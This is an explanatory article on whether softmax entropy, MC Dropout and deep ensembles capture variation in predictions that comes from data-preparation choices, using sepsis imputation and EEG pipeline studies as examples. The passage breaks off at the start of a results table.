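# Do softmax entropy, MC Dropout and deep ensembles capture variation from data-preparation choices?

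## What do these three methods measure, and what is a data-preparation choice?

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification means giving a model's prediction a number that indicates how far to trust it. A hospital can use this number to decide which automated diagnoses a doctor should review. Three common ways to compute it for neural networks that classify inputs are softmax entropy, Monte Carlo (MC) Dropout and deep ensembles. All three start from an input that someone has already prepared, for example by filling gaps in a patient's record, filtering a brain recording, or cropping and shrinking a photograph. The full sequence of these steps, from the raw record to the model's input, is the pipeline, and most data allow more than one reasonable pipeline.

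Suppose an intensive care patient's record has no current value for lactate, a blood chemical that often rises in sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to infection. Two common ways to fill the gap are to carry the last measurement forward and to insert the average over the training patients. This patient's last measurement, six hours old, was high. A network outputs 0.95 for sepsis if that value is carried forward, but 0.05 for sepsis (0.95 for no sepsis) if the average is inserted, so either output looks confident on its own.

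The patient and the numbers are an illustration, but both ways of filling the gap are used in practice, and the choice affects who gets flagged. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, compared ten ways of handling missing values on the records of 40,336 patients. If a unit of 100 beds raised alerts on ten patients, carrying values forward and filling in averages would produce lists that differ by about four names. Their classifier was a set of boosted decision trees, not a neural network. Its calibrated probabilities never went above 0.27, so the study does not show any patient's predicted probability changing from 0.95 to 0.05.

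### Softmax entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read them as class probabilities. Softmax entropy measures how spread out they are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. With two classes and natural logarithms, entropy is highest, at 0.693, when each class has probability 0.5. It falls to 0.325 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.199 for 0.95 and 0.05, and to zero when either class has probability 1. Entropy does not depend on which class is more probable, so the sepsis patient gets the same value, 0.199, under both ways of filling the gap, even though the predicted class is different.

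Entropy takes very little computation, just one pass through one trained network, and it remains a standard baseline. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) included it in a benchmark of more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets, covering three eye diseases. They also computed an even simpler score, one minus the largest class probability. With two classes, both scores rank inputs in the same order because both fall as the larger probability rises.

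Softmax entropy is low whenever a network puts most of the probability on a few classes, whether or not the training data support that prediction. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a sketch of a one-dimensional problem whose training data lie in a middle interval. Far outside that interval, the fitted curve continues in the same direction, and the softmax turns its large value into a probability of 1. The entropy there is zero, even though the training data barely constrain the curve.

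### MC Dropout

Their remedy, MC Dropout, builds on dropout, an earlier training technique. Dropout switches off randomly selected units for each training example, which helps prevent the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off at prediction time and scale the weights to compensate, but MC Dropout leaves it on.

MC Dropout trains a single network with dropout in the usual way. It then passes the same input through that network $T$ times, changing only the random selection of units that are turned off. The prediction is the average of the $T$ sets of class probabilities, and the uncertainty is their spread, usually measured as a standard deviation.

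Gal and Ghahramani gave a mathematical reason to treat that spread as meaningful by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts a probability distribution over functions. On that reading, each random selection of units is a sample from the set of weights that the training data leave plausible. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) pointed out that any sensible approximation to a Bayesian posterior has to depend on the training data, but engineers often set the dropout rate without using the data. When the rate is set this way, they argued, it makes more sense to see dropout as averaging over many networks that share their weights.

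Current uses of MC Dropout vary considerably. Jebeli and colleagues ran 50 passes per photograph, where earlier work had used five or ten. They applied their 10% dropout rate to a small linear layer trained on top of a large pretrained network with frozen weights. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations and learns a separate dropout rate for each layer during training. Those networks predict quantities such as air pressure over a car body, so the paper measures uncertainty by the variance across passes at each point rather than by entropy.

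### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train $M$ separate networks of the same design, with five as the recommended default. Each network starts from its own random weights and goes through the training examples in its own random order. At prediction time, all the networks receive the same input, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their class probabilities. The disagreement among them is the uncertainty estimate.

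Every network in the recipe is deliberately trained on the full training set. An older way to make ensemble members differ is to give each one a random resample of the data, but such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made performance worse. Random starting weights and random data order produced enough variety by themselves. The variation in a standard deep ensemble is therefore seed variation, meaning differences between trained models that come only from random initialisation and data order.

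In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), astronomers used the method in this form to tell real objects in the sky from image artefacts. They trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on the same dataset, starting from different random weights, then averaged the probabilities and used the standard deviation as the uncertainty. In the retinal benchmark, Jebeli and colleagues instead trained only five small classification layers on top of one frozen network, each with its own split into training and validation data. The members of their ensemble therefore differ somewhat in their training examples, but not in how the network turns a photograph into features.

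An ensemble's members can also settle on very similar solutions, and Tangsali and colleagues note that the spread of predictions is then narrow even when the shared prediction is wrong.

### Disagreement, and two kinds of uncertainty

A standard deviation is one way to summarise how far several predictions differ. The usual alternative for class probabilities is mutual information. Write $p_n$ for the prediction of network (or dropout pass) $n$, and $\bar p$ for the average of all $N$ predictions. Then

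$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

that is, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose four networks all output a probability of 0.5 for sepsis. The average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. The predictions are uncertain but identical. If two networks output 0.95 and the other two 0.05, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each individual entropy is only 0.199. The mutual information is then 0.495 because the networks make confident, conflicting predictions. If the four outputs were 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96, mutual information would drop to about 0.0005. Four networks that all received the patient's record with the same value filled in for a missing entry could easily produce outputs this close together, whether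 or not they predicted sepsis.

The choice between standard deviation and mutual information as a summary of disagreement seems to matter little in practice. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the rank correlation between the two on the same sets of predictions (Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two scores order the samples identically) was between 0.85 and 0.98 for MC Dropout and in almost the same range for ensembles.

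The two terms of the formula are often called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself; for example, two patients with identical records can fare differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right predictor, and more data or better knowledge can reduce it. The retinal benchmark, like much other work, uses the average individual entropy as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part.

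The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less settled than the arithmetic. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the input, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. They argue that the two do not always add up to the total, and show that what counts as aleatoric depends on how the analyst handles missing data. The input is whatever the pipeline produces, so if the pipeline replaces a missing lactate value with the average, the input no longer shows that the last reading was high. The outcome may then look more random than it would if that reading had been kept.

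### Kinds of preparation choice

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) treats every step between the rawest available data and the learning algorithm's input as preprocessing. Five kinds of step recur in the experiments on changing predictions.

- Filtering removes part of a signal. Analysts of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp, commonly cut off everything below 0.1 Hz or everything below 0.5 Hz. At the upper end the cut may fall at 45 Hz or at 30 Hz.
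- Imputation fills in missing values. The filler can be the mean, the median, a random draw from the observed values, the last measurement, or the output of a separate model trained for the purpose.
- Outlier removal deals with extreme values. Winsorizing pulls anything beyond a limit, such as the 1st or 99th percentile, back to that limit. An analyst can also throw out the whole record, or a whole stretch of a recording.
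- Resizing fits images to the dimensions a network accepts. For the retinal benchmark, software located the retina, cropped to its circle, padded the result to a square and scaled it to 392 by 392 pixels.
- Text formatting is the layout of a question for a language model: the line breaks, the punctuation, whether the answer options carry letters or numbers. The question itself stays the same.

The order of the steps is also a choice. Sauer and colleagues give the example of taking logarithms before or after replacing missing values with the mean, which leads to different replacement values.

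Some of these steps act on every new input and others only on the training set, which determines how each step can affect a prediction. Steps that change only the features, such as imputation or filtering, have to run again on each new record, in the same order as in training. Sauer and colleagues therefore treat them as part of the model, which becomes a chain of functions, $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, where $f_1$ might fill in missing values, $f_2$ take logarithms and $f_3$ classify. Many of these steps also use values estimated from the training data, such as the mean that replaces a missing value, and re-estimating them on new data may undermine the model.

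Oversampling, by contrast, applies only during training, where it repeats examples of a rare class to give them more weight. The same goes for the random flips, small rotations and colour changes that Jebeli and colleagues applied to their training photographs. Whether outlier handling continues after training depends on the method. Winsorizing also applies to each new patient's data, while deleting outlying records usually affects only training, because a deployed system still has to make a prediction for a patient with unusual values. A step confined to the training set can change a prediction only by producing a different trained model.

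In *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, Hoffmann, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2021) define data preprocessing uncertainty as the uncertainty that arises from the decisions an analyst must make in selecting the data and in defining, cleaning and transforming the variables. They class it as epistemic, along with uncertainty about the model, its parameters and the computational method, and they class sampling and measurement uncertainty as random. A few options at each step of an analysis can produce many possible analyses. In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) studied whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect later complications. They considered two ways of treating missing values, two models for estimating unmeasured oxygen levels, two ways of setting those models' parameters,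 two ways of averaging over an operation, and three ways of coding and testing the result, which together give 48 analyses of one dataset.

Statisticians apply the term to the result of a study, such as a p-value or an estimated effect. For a classifier, it applies to one prediction about one patient. Statisticians classify preprocessing uncertainty as epistemic, but in machine learning the mutual information of an ensemble, also called "epistemic", measures disagreement between sets of weights under a single pipeline.

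### Two ways to test a prediction

There are two ways to test whether a prediction depends on the pipeline. Let $r$ be a raw record, $A$ and $B$ two pipelines, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ models trained on data prepared with $A$ and $B$. A fixed-model test changes only how the input is prepared, comparing $f_A(A(r))$ with $f_A(B(r))$. A retrained-model test also trains a new model for each pipeline, comparing $f_A(A(r))$ with $f_B(B(r))$.

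In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed-model test on EEG recordings. They trained a network under one pipeline, then gave it the same recordings prepared in 128 ways. On one dataset, 42% of its predictions changed on average. In the sepsis study, Siddappa and colleagues ran a retrained-model test, fitting a separate classifier with identical settings for each way of handling missing values.

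The first design suits a clinic that runs a finished model on data from its own software and wants to know whether its way of preparing a record would change the answer. The second suits the team that builds the model and wants to know whether a given patient would have received a different answer if the team had chosen another pipeline at the start. Only the second can detect the effect of steps confined to the training set, such as oversampling.

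The answer in a fixed-model test can change because the record is ambiguous and different reasonable preparations bring out different evidence. It can also change because the model's training data did not include that kind of input. If the network in the sepsis example was trained on records with values carried forward, a record with an average in the gap differs slightly from its training data, and that difference alone could cause some of the swing from 0.95 to 0.05.

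There is good evidence that such mismatches do harm. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios in which clinical risk models were developed and deployed with various methods of handling missing data. When missing values were replaced with the mean at deployment, models developed with any other imputation method lost calibration (the agreement between predicted and observed risk), whatever had caused the values to be missing. The study used logistic regressions and did not count changed predictions, so it doesn't show what share of the EEG changes comes from mismatch. But it makes it hard to attribute all of those changes to ambiguous recordings.

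Hou and colleagues defend their design by arguing that laboratories and software defaults differ, so a trained decoder may well receive the same recording prepared in another defensible way. That is a reasonable answer to the clinic's question, but it doesn't answer the team's.

Retraining removes the mismatch because each model sees inputs prepared the same way as its training data. But two networks trained on identical data from different random seeds disagree on some inputs, so some of the changes between $f_A$ and $f_B$ would have happened without any change of pipeline. Siddappa and colleagues used one fixed seed throughout, which makes their comparison repeatable. Separating the effect of the seed from that of the pipeline also requires retraining several times under a single pipeline, changing only the seed, and counting how many predictions change.

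## Why do the estimates leave data preparation out?

A deep ensemble consists of networks trained under the same data-preparation pipeline with different seeds. Disagreement among its members therefore measures seed variation, which any effect of the pipeline must be distinguished from. This disagreement does not include variation from the choice of pipeline, because every member learns from data prepared in the same way and receives the same prepared input. MC Dropout and softmax entropy also leave out this variation.

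| Method | What differs between predictions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | Nothing, since there is one prediction | Weights, training data, pipeline, prepared input |
| MC Dropout | Which units are off | Trained weights, training data, pipeline, prepared input |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and data order, and so the trained weights | Network design, training data, pipeline, prepared input |

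If the pipeline fills the gap in the sepsis patient's record with the average, every dropout pass and every ensemble member works from that average. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, describe ensembles and MC Dropout as methods that "sample over weights at fixed data", and fixing the data also fixes the choices made in preparing them.

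### How much of the variation an ensemble measures

The members of an ensemble also all train on the same set of examples. Two research groups have measured how much variation this leaves out, and their method applies to data-preparation pipelines too.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, treat a network's prediction $\hat y$ for an input $x$ as the result of two random draws: the training dataset $D$ and the seed $\gamma$. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the prediction into two parts:

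$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y \mid x, D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y \mid x, D]\big)$$

The first term, the procedural part, is the variance in predictions across networks trained with different seeds on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. The second term, the data part, measures how much the predictions differ between datasets after averaging over seeds within each one. A deep ensemble uses only one dataset, so it can estimate the procedural part but not the data part.

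Testing this requires many datasets from the same source, so Jiménez and colleagues created a synthetic one. It is a curve over a single input that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. They drew 20 datasets from it, trained networks with 10 seeds on each, and used the variance across all 200 networks as the reference. The variance of a standard 10-network ensemble was lower than this total and much closer to the procedural part alone. With 100 training points, the reference variance averaged 0.041, compared with 0.007 for the ensemble and 0.009 for MC Dropout. With 500 points, the averages were 0.013, 0.004 and 0.008.

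These averages probably overstate how much of the shortfall comes from leaving out the data part. The procedural part was larger than the data part at almost every input, so an ensemble that measured the procedural part perfectly should have recovered at least about half of the total, but the ensemble recovered only a sixth. The input-by-input comparison is better evidence for the explanation than the averages.

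A second experiment, on New York taxi trips, gives a clearer result. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million training records into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of trip duration. Their figures imply an average total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 is procedural. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, close to the procedural part and about a third below the total. MC Dropout's estimate was 0.0106, but its spread depends on the dropout rate, which they fixed at 0.2 in advance, so the size of the estimate is weak evidence about which source of variation it captures.

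Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, make a similar split for classifiers, using mutual information, and reach a friendlier verdict on ensembles. They imitate fresh datasets with the bootstrap, which here means giving every training example a random weight and retraining. Let $\hat p$ be the class probabilities from a network trained on reweighted dataset $D$ with seed $s$. Subtracting and adding back the entropy of the prediction averaged over seeds alone turns the mutual information across all such networks into a sum:

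$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}\,\hat p) - \mathbb{E}_D\, H(\mathbb{E}_s\,\hat p)}_{\text{resampling term}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s\,\hat p) - \mathbb{E}_s\, H(\hat p)\big]}_{\text{seed term}}$$

The seed term has the same form as the mutual information of an ordinary ensemble, except that an ordinary ensemble trains on the original dataset instead of reweighted versions of it.

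For each of three tasks, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on the full data and another 25 on each of 25 reweighted datasets, or 650 networks per task. For the fourth and largest task, ImageNet, they used 10 in place of 25. The ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs, and the last column is a rank correlation.

| Dataset | Training examples | Resampling term ÷ seed term | Ensemble estimate ÷ seed term | Correlation of ensemble estimate with seed term |
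|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

On all four, the ensemble's estimate closely matched the seed term in size and order, and the seed term was larger than the resampling term. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they measure most of the epistemic uncertainty. That seems fair for CIFAR-10, but for the skin lesions the ensemble leaves out a resampling term two thirds the size of the seed term. The result also depends somewhat on the kind of bootstrap. When they drew examples with replacement, which drops some examples, the ratio of the resampling term to the seed term on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

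The results look quite different on chemistry data. Prastalo and Jablonka trained small networks on nine datasets of 304 to 4,658 examples, mostly to classify molecules by properties such as toxicity. Two networks, each trained on its own resample of the same training set, differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average but disagreed on about 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. Seeds do not seem to have caused most of this disagreement, because averaging over them removed little of it on most datasets. When Prastalo and Jablonka replaced each network with an ensemble of five seeds, the disagreement rate changed by between −4.6 and +0.3 percentage points, and by less than one point on eight of the nine datasets. Averaging five networks trained on five different resamples cut the rate by 4.0 to 10.5 points.

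A source of variation that an ensemble leaves out can therefore be minor on one dataset and dominant on another, and the ensemble doesn't show how large it is. This matters for data preparation because none of these three papers varied the pipeline. Jain and Bates shrank every ImageNet photograph to 32 by 32 pixels and cut or padded every news article to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for all their networks. Prastalo and Jablonka turned molecules into fixed lists of chemical features before resampling. Their resampled datasets differ in which examples they contain or how much weight each example gets, but all went through the same preparation.

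### Errors that every member shares

Variance is only one source of prediction error. Jiménez and colleagues also studied bias, the error that remains after averaging over datasets and seeds. Where their curve oscillated quickly, the networks all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way. The predictions were wrong but close together, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low there.

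The error did appear in the output, but under the wrong label. Each network also estimated how noisy the data were, and when a network's mean prediction $\hat f(x)$ misses the true curve $f(x)$, the expected noise estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the real noise. The squared error is simply added to the noise. A user would conclude that the outcome is unpredictable at that point, when in fact the curve there is almost free of noise and the networks have failed to learn it.

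Medical images provide a case outside the simulation. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design, on abdominal scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The networks in each set of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer, yet some diagnoses depended on the seed. Predictions differed between networks for 1.2% of the blood cell images with one design and for half of the breast ultrasound images with another.

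They then tried a rule under which an ensemble answers only if all its members agree. The rule raised agreement between ensembles on most datasets, and the answers given under it were more often correct. On chest X-rays, however, many unanimous answers were wrong. With one of the designs, the best of the 50 networks had an error rate of 16.4%, yet two networks picked at random disagreed on only 2.7% of predictions. The labels are yes-or-no, so two networks that are both wrong have made the same mistake. Because the networks were wrong much more often than they disagreed, they must have shared nearly all of their mistakes.

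The study does not establish where the shared errors came from, but one source may be a data-preparation choice: how to treat X-ray training labels marked "uncertain". Lockfisch and colleagues counted these labels as positive for three of the five conditions in the test and negative for the other two. The benchmark they compared against had tried five ways of treating such labels. All 50 networks were trained under the same rule, so if it introduced an error about a condition, they would all have learned it, and their agreement would not reveal it. Testing this would require retraining under another rule, which Lockfisch and colleagues did not do.

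### Adding the pipeline to the formula

Extending the split to pipelines takes one more variable. Let $P$ be the pipeline, with a weight on each reasonable option, $\theta$ the weights of a network, and $Y$ the unknown label of one raw record. The chain rule for mutual information states that what two variables together reveal about $Y$ equals what the first reveals, plus what the second adds once the first is known:

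$$I(Y; P, \theta) = I(Y; P) + I(Y; \theta \mid P)$$

To compute the terms, write $p_{P,\theta}$ for the class probabilities from network $\theta$ under pipeline $P$, $\bar p_P$ for their average over the networks under that pipeline, and $\bar p$ for the average over everything. Then

$$I(Y; P) = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_P\, H(\bar p_P)$$

$$I(Y; \theta \mid P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[H(\bar p_P) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid P}\, H(p_{P,\theta})\big]$$

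The algebra is the same as in Jain and Bates, with pipelines in place of resampled datasets. The bracket in the last line is the ordinary mutual information of an ensemble. A standard deep ensemble computes it for the one pipeline its builders chose, which gives an estimate of $I(Y;\theta \mid P)$. The ensemble cannot estimate $I(Y; P)$, because that term compares average predictions between pipelines and the ensemble has only one.

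Suppose there are two pipelines with equal weight. Every member of an ensemble outputs 0.95 for sepsis under pipeline $A$, and every member outputs 0.10 under pipeline $B$. The members agree perfectly under each pipeline, so the ensemble's disagreement is zero whichever pipeline the hospital uses. The average over both pipelines is 0.525. In bits (logarithms to base 2, so that two-class entropy peaks at 1), the entropy of 0.525 is 0.998, the entropy of 0.95 is 0.286 and the entropy of 0.10 is 0.469. The omitted term is therefore

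$$I(Y; P) = 0.998 - \frac{0.286 + 0.469}{2} \approx 0.62 \text{ bits}$$

This value would be 0.43 with natural logarithms. Softmax entropy does no better than the ensemble here. For a hospital that uses pipeline $A$, it is 0.286 bits, less than a third of the entropy of the prediction averaged over both pipelines.

Conversely, if the members split evenly between 0.95 and 0.05 under both pipelines, the ensemble's disagreement is 0.71 bits and the pipeline term is zero. The two terms therefore don't have to rise or fall together.

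The size of the pipeline term depends on the weights, which no dataset supplies. In the example, an analyst who considers pipeline $A$ far more defensible and gives it a weight of 0.9 would get about 0.27 bits, less than half as much. An ordinary ensemble puts all the weight on one pipeline, which makes the term zero by assumption. That is sensible if there is only one acceptable way to prepare the data, but there is usually more than one acceptable way to handle a missing lactate value.

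The formula covers both fixed-model and retrained-model tests. In a retrained-model test, averaging over seeds within each pipeline keeps seed variation out of $I(Y;P)$, but only with enough seeds. With one network per pipeline, $\bar p_P$ is a single network's prediction, so $I(Y;P)$ includes differences between seeds as well as differences between pipelines.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, give a general version of this argument for any measure, such as variance or entropy, under which a mixture of predictions is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. They average in stages over parameters, models and datasets, and each stage contributes its own term, so a stage for pipelines can be added in the same way. With variance, the pipeline term is the variance of the average predictions $\bar p_P$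 between pipelines. In the sepsis example, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.425 between pipelines, compared with zero within each pipeline.

Panero and colleagues' notation shows how easily such a stage can be left out. All their formulas are conditional on a setting, fixed by the analyst, that controls how strictly the model must satisfy a fairness rule. They drop this setting from the notation to keep the formulas readable, and they tell the reader so. In most work with ensembles, every probability in the formula for mutual information is likewise conditional on the pipeline, but the formula has no symbol for it and few users would think to add one.

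### Can a score track variation it leaves out?

Leaving out variation from data preparation is a defect if someone reads the estimate as the total uncertainty of a prediction. But many users only want to rank predictions by uncertainty. For example, a hospital might send the least certain tenth of its cases to a doctor. A score that left out this variation would still serve the hospital well if it happened to be high for the patients whose predicted diagnosis depends on how the data were prepared.

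In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, the data part and the procedural part were strongly correlated. If an input's prediction changed with the seed, it also tended to change with the dataset. An ensemble that measures only the procedural part could therefore still rank inputs roughly correctly for both.

For a fixed model, there is also a geometric reason to expect low-confidence predictions to be the most likely to flip. A classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each class, and a prediction flips when a change moves the input across the boundary between them. Inputs close to the boundary need only a small change to cross it, and they also tend to get probabilities near 0.5.

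With two classes, the network computes a logit, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class, and the predicted class changes when $z$ changes sign. A prediction of 0.55 has a logit of 0.20, and a prediction of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Suppose that preparing the inputs differently lowers both logits by 0.5. The first prediction falls to 0.43 and flips, while the second falls to 0.92 and does not. If every input's logit moves by about the same amount, the flips will all be among the least confident predictions.

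Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the boundary argument is valid exactly when a model is margin-consistent. This means that ordering all inputs by logit margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, gives the same order as ordering them by input margin, the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. In a margin-consistent model, for any size of input change, some cut-off on the logit margin perfectly separates the inputs whose predicted class can be altered by a change of that size from those whose class cannot. Conversely, if such a cut-off exists for every size, the model is margin-consistent.

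Real models come close to the condition, at least when they have been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to alter the prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the logit margin identified vulnerable images in 32 image classifiers trained this way. They counted an image as vulnerable if an attack could flip its prediction by changing each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. They used the AUROC, which here is the chance that the margin ranks a random vulnerable image as more vulnerable than a random image that isn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for 30 of the models.

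This is good evidence that confidence can reveal how close an input is to the decision boundary, but it applies only partly to data-preparation pipelines. Most classifiers in hospitals and laboratories have not been trained to resist attacks, and Ngnawé and colleagues note that the input margin may mean little for fragile models, since every input lies close to the boundary. An attack also searches for the worst possible change of a given size. Switching the filter or imputation method involves no such search, so a change of that size is less likely to flip the prediction, but the changes can be far larger than 3%.

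Whether a prediction flips depends on how far the pipeline moves the logit compared with how far the logit is from zero, and confidence measures only the distance from zero. In the sepsis example, going from 0.95 to 0.10 lowers the logit by 5.1. A drop of that size would also flip a prediction of 0.99, so high confidence would rule out a flip only for the most extreme predictions. The size of the change also varies between patients. The choice of imputation method doesn't affect a patient with a complete record, so it can't flip even a prediction of 0.51 for that patient, but it can flip a prediction of 0.95 for a patient with a missing lactate value.

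Sometimes no uncertainty score can capture the effect of a data-preparation choice, because the preparation has already removed the information needed. Suppose two patients have missing lactate values and otherwise identical records. The first patient's last reading was high, and the second's equaled the training average. A pipeline that fills in the average produces the same input for both, so softmax entropy, MC Dropout and a deep ensemble must each give the two patients the same uncertainty. If the hospital had carried the last reading forward instead, the same model's prediction could have changed for the first patient but not for the second.

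Work on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, suggests that sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs differ in practice. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares MC Dropout with test-time augmentation, which repeats a prediction on altered copies of the same image. Along the edges of blood vessels and in thin vessels, predictions on the altered copies tend to disagree strongly even where MC Dropout shows only moderate uncertainty. Like a change of pipeline, these alterations should not change the answer, though they are usually milder.

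The harm from overconfidence depends on whether it affects all predictions evenly. Suppose training had doubled every logit a two-class network produces. The decision boundary and the ranking of predictions by confidence would stay the same, and the same predictions would flip when data preparation changed. A review based on that ranking would work as before. But a prediction's confidence of 0.95 would become 0.997, so a hospital that reviews everything below 0.97 would no longer check it.

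When overconfidence is uneven, the ranking fails too. In two of the 32 models that Ngnawé and colleagues studied, the logit margin was only loosely related to the input margin. One of the two was among the most accurate models on ordinary images, at 94%, and also did comparatively well under attack. To catch 95% of its vulnerable images, a user would have had to flag 83% of the sound ones. The user could not have predicted this from the model's accuracy or its resistance to attack. Across the models, how well the logit margin tracked the input margin did not depend on how well a model withstood attacks.

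When a team retrains the model, the boundary moves as well as the input. Confidence under one model reflects the input's distance to that model's boundary, and the theorem can't be used to predict where the next model's boundary will be.

Confidence predicts disagreements fairly well when the new model is only a slight variation of the old one. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test examples by the entropy of a single network and counted how many of the disagreements between retrained networks fell in the most uncertain tenth. That tenth contained 21% to 47% of them, depending on the dataset, compared with 10% for a random ranking. Entropy trailed a ranking by each example's measured rate of disagreement by only 1 to 13 percentage points. Even with the measured ranking, the top tenth contained only 25% to 60% of disagreements, because they are spread across many examples. Ten retrained networks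 form 45 pairs, and at most 25 of these pairs (56%) can disagree on a two-class prediction, which happens when the networks split five against five. On the dataset where the average disagreement rate was 21.8%, the top tenth could therefore hold at most about a quarter of all disagreements. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) reports a similar result: a model built to estimate its own uncertainty also helped identify examples whose predictions were unstable when the dataset was updated.

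Both results concern new training data prepared in the same way. Resampling a dataset probably shifts the boundary a little, so the examples that change class are mostly those between the old and new boundaries, where confidence is low. A new pipeline can also change the evidence available for the network to learn from. A network trained on carried-forward lactate values can learn that a high last reading predicts sepsis, whereas a network trained on averages never gets that reading for patients with a gap. For those patients, the two networks' boundaries could be far apart and both networks could be confident. How often this happens has to be measured. Hou and colleagues' study of EEG recordings measured the correlation directly for the simpler case of a fixed model.

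## What did the direct test on brain recordings find?

EEG electrodes pick up weak voltages from the scalp, mixed with noise from muscles, eye movements and electrical equipment, so researchers usually clean a recording before classifying it. In their fixed-model test, Hou and colleagues counted how often a trained network's predictions changed when only the cleaning changed. On three datasets, they also measured how closely softmax entropy and MC Dropout tracked those changes.

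### One network and 128 pipelines

The study varies seven preparation steps, each with two settings. The high-pass filter, which removes slow drifts, has a cutoff of either 0.1 Hz or 0.5 Hz. Several other steps are either on or off, including artifact subspace reconstruction, which removes brief bursts of unusually strong activity; channel repair, which replaces the signal from faulty electrodes; and epoch rejection, which deals with stretches of recording that contain extreme values. This gives $2^7 = 128$ combinations, each of which is one pipeline.

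Training uses a single pipeline, called the anchor. The main network is the small convolutional design that *EEGNet* (2016) introduced for several kinds of EEG task. Once trained, it classifies every test trial under all 128 pipelines. A trial is a short stretch of recording with one label, such as a few seconds in which someone imagines moving a hand. The flip rate is the share of predictions that differ from the prediction for the same trial under the anchor. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so seed variation cannot cause the flips.

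The six datasets cover four kinds of task. MOABB's *Data Summary*, part of the documentation for a library of public EEG datasets, defines two of them. In motor imagery, a person imagines making a movement and the network has to identify which one. In BCI-IV-2a, nine people, each wearing 22 electrodes, imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue. PhysionetMI is a larger motor imagery dataset, with 109 people wearing 64 electrodes each.

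The P300 is a peak in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. In a P300 task, symbols flash on a screen while a person concentrates on one of them, and the network classifies each flash as target or non-target. Two of the study's four datasets are of this kind. In the other two, the network identifies the stage of sleep (Sleep-EDF) or an emotion (SEED-IV).

### How many predictions flipped?

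Flip rates varied widely between datasets. The accuracy figures below are averages over the 128 pipelines, and the last column shows the accuracy possible without using the EEG, by guessing or always choosing the most common class.

| Dataset | Classes | Flip rate | Accuracy | Accuracy without the EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
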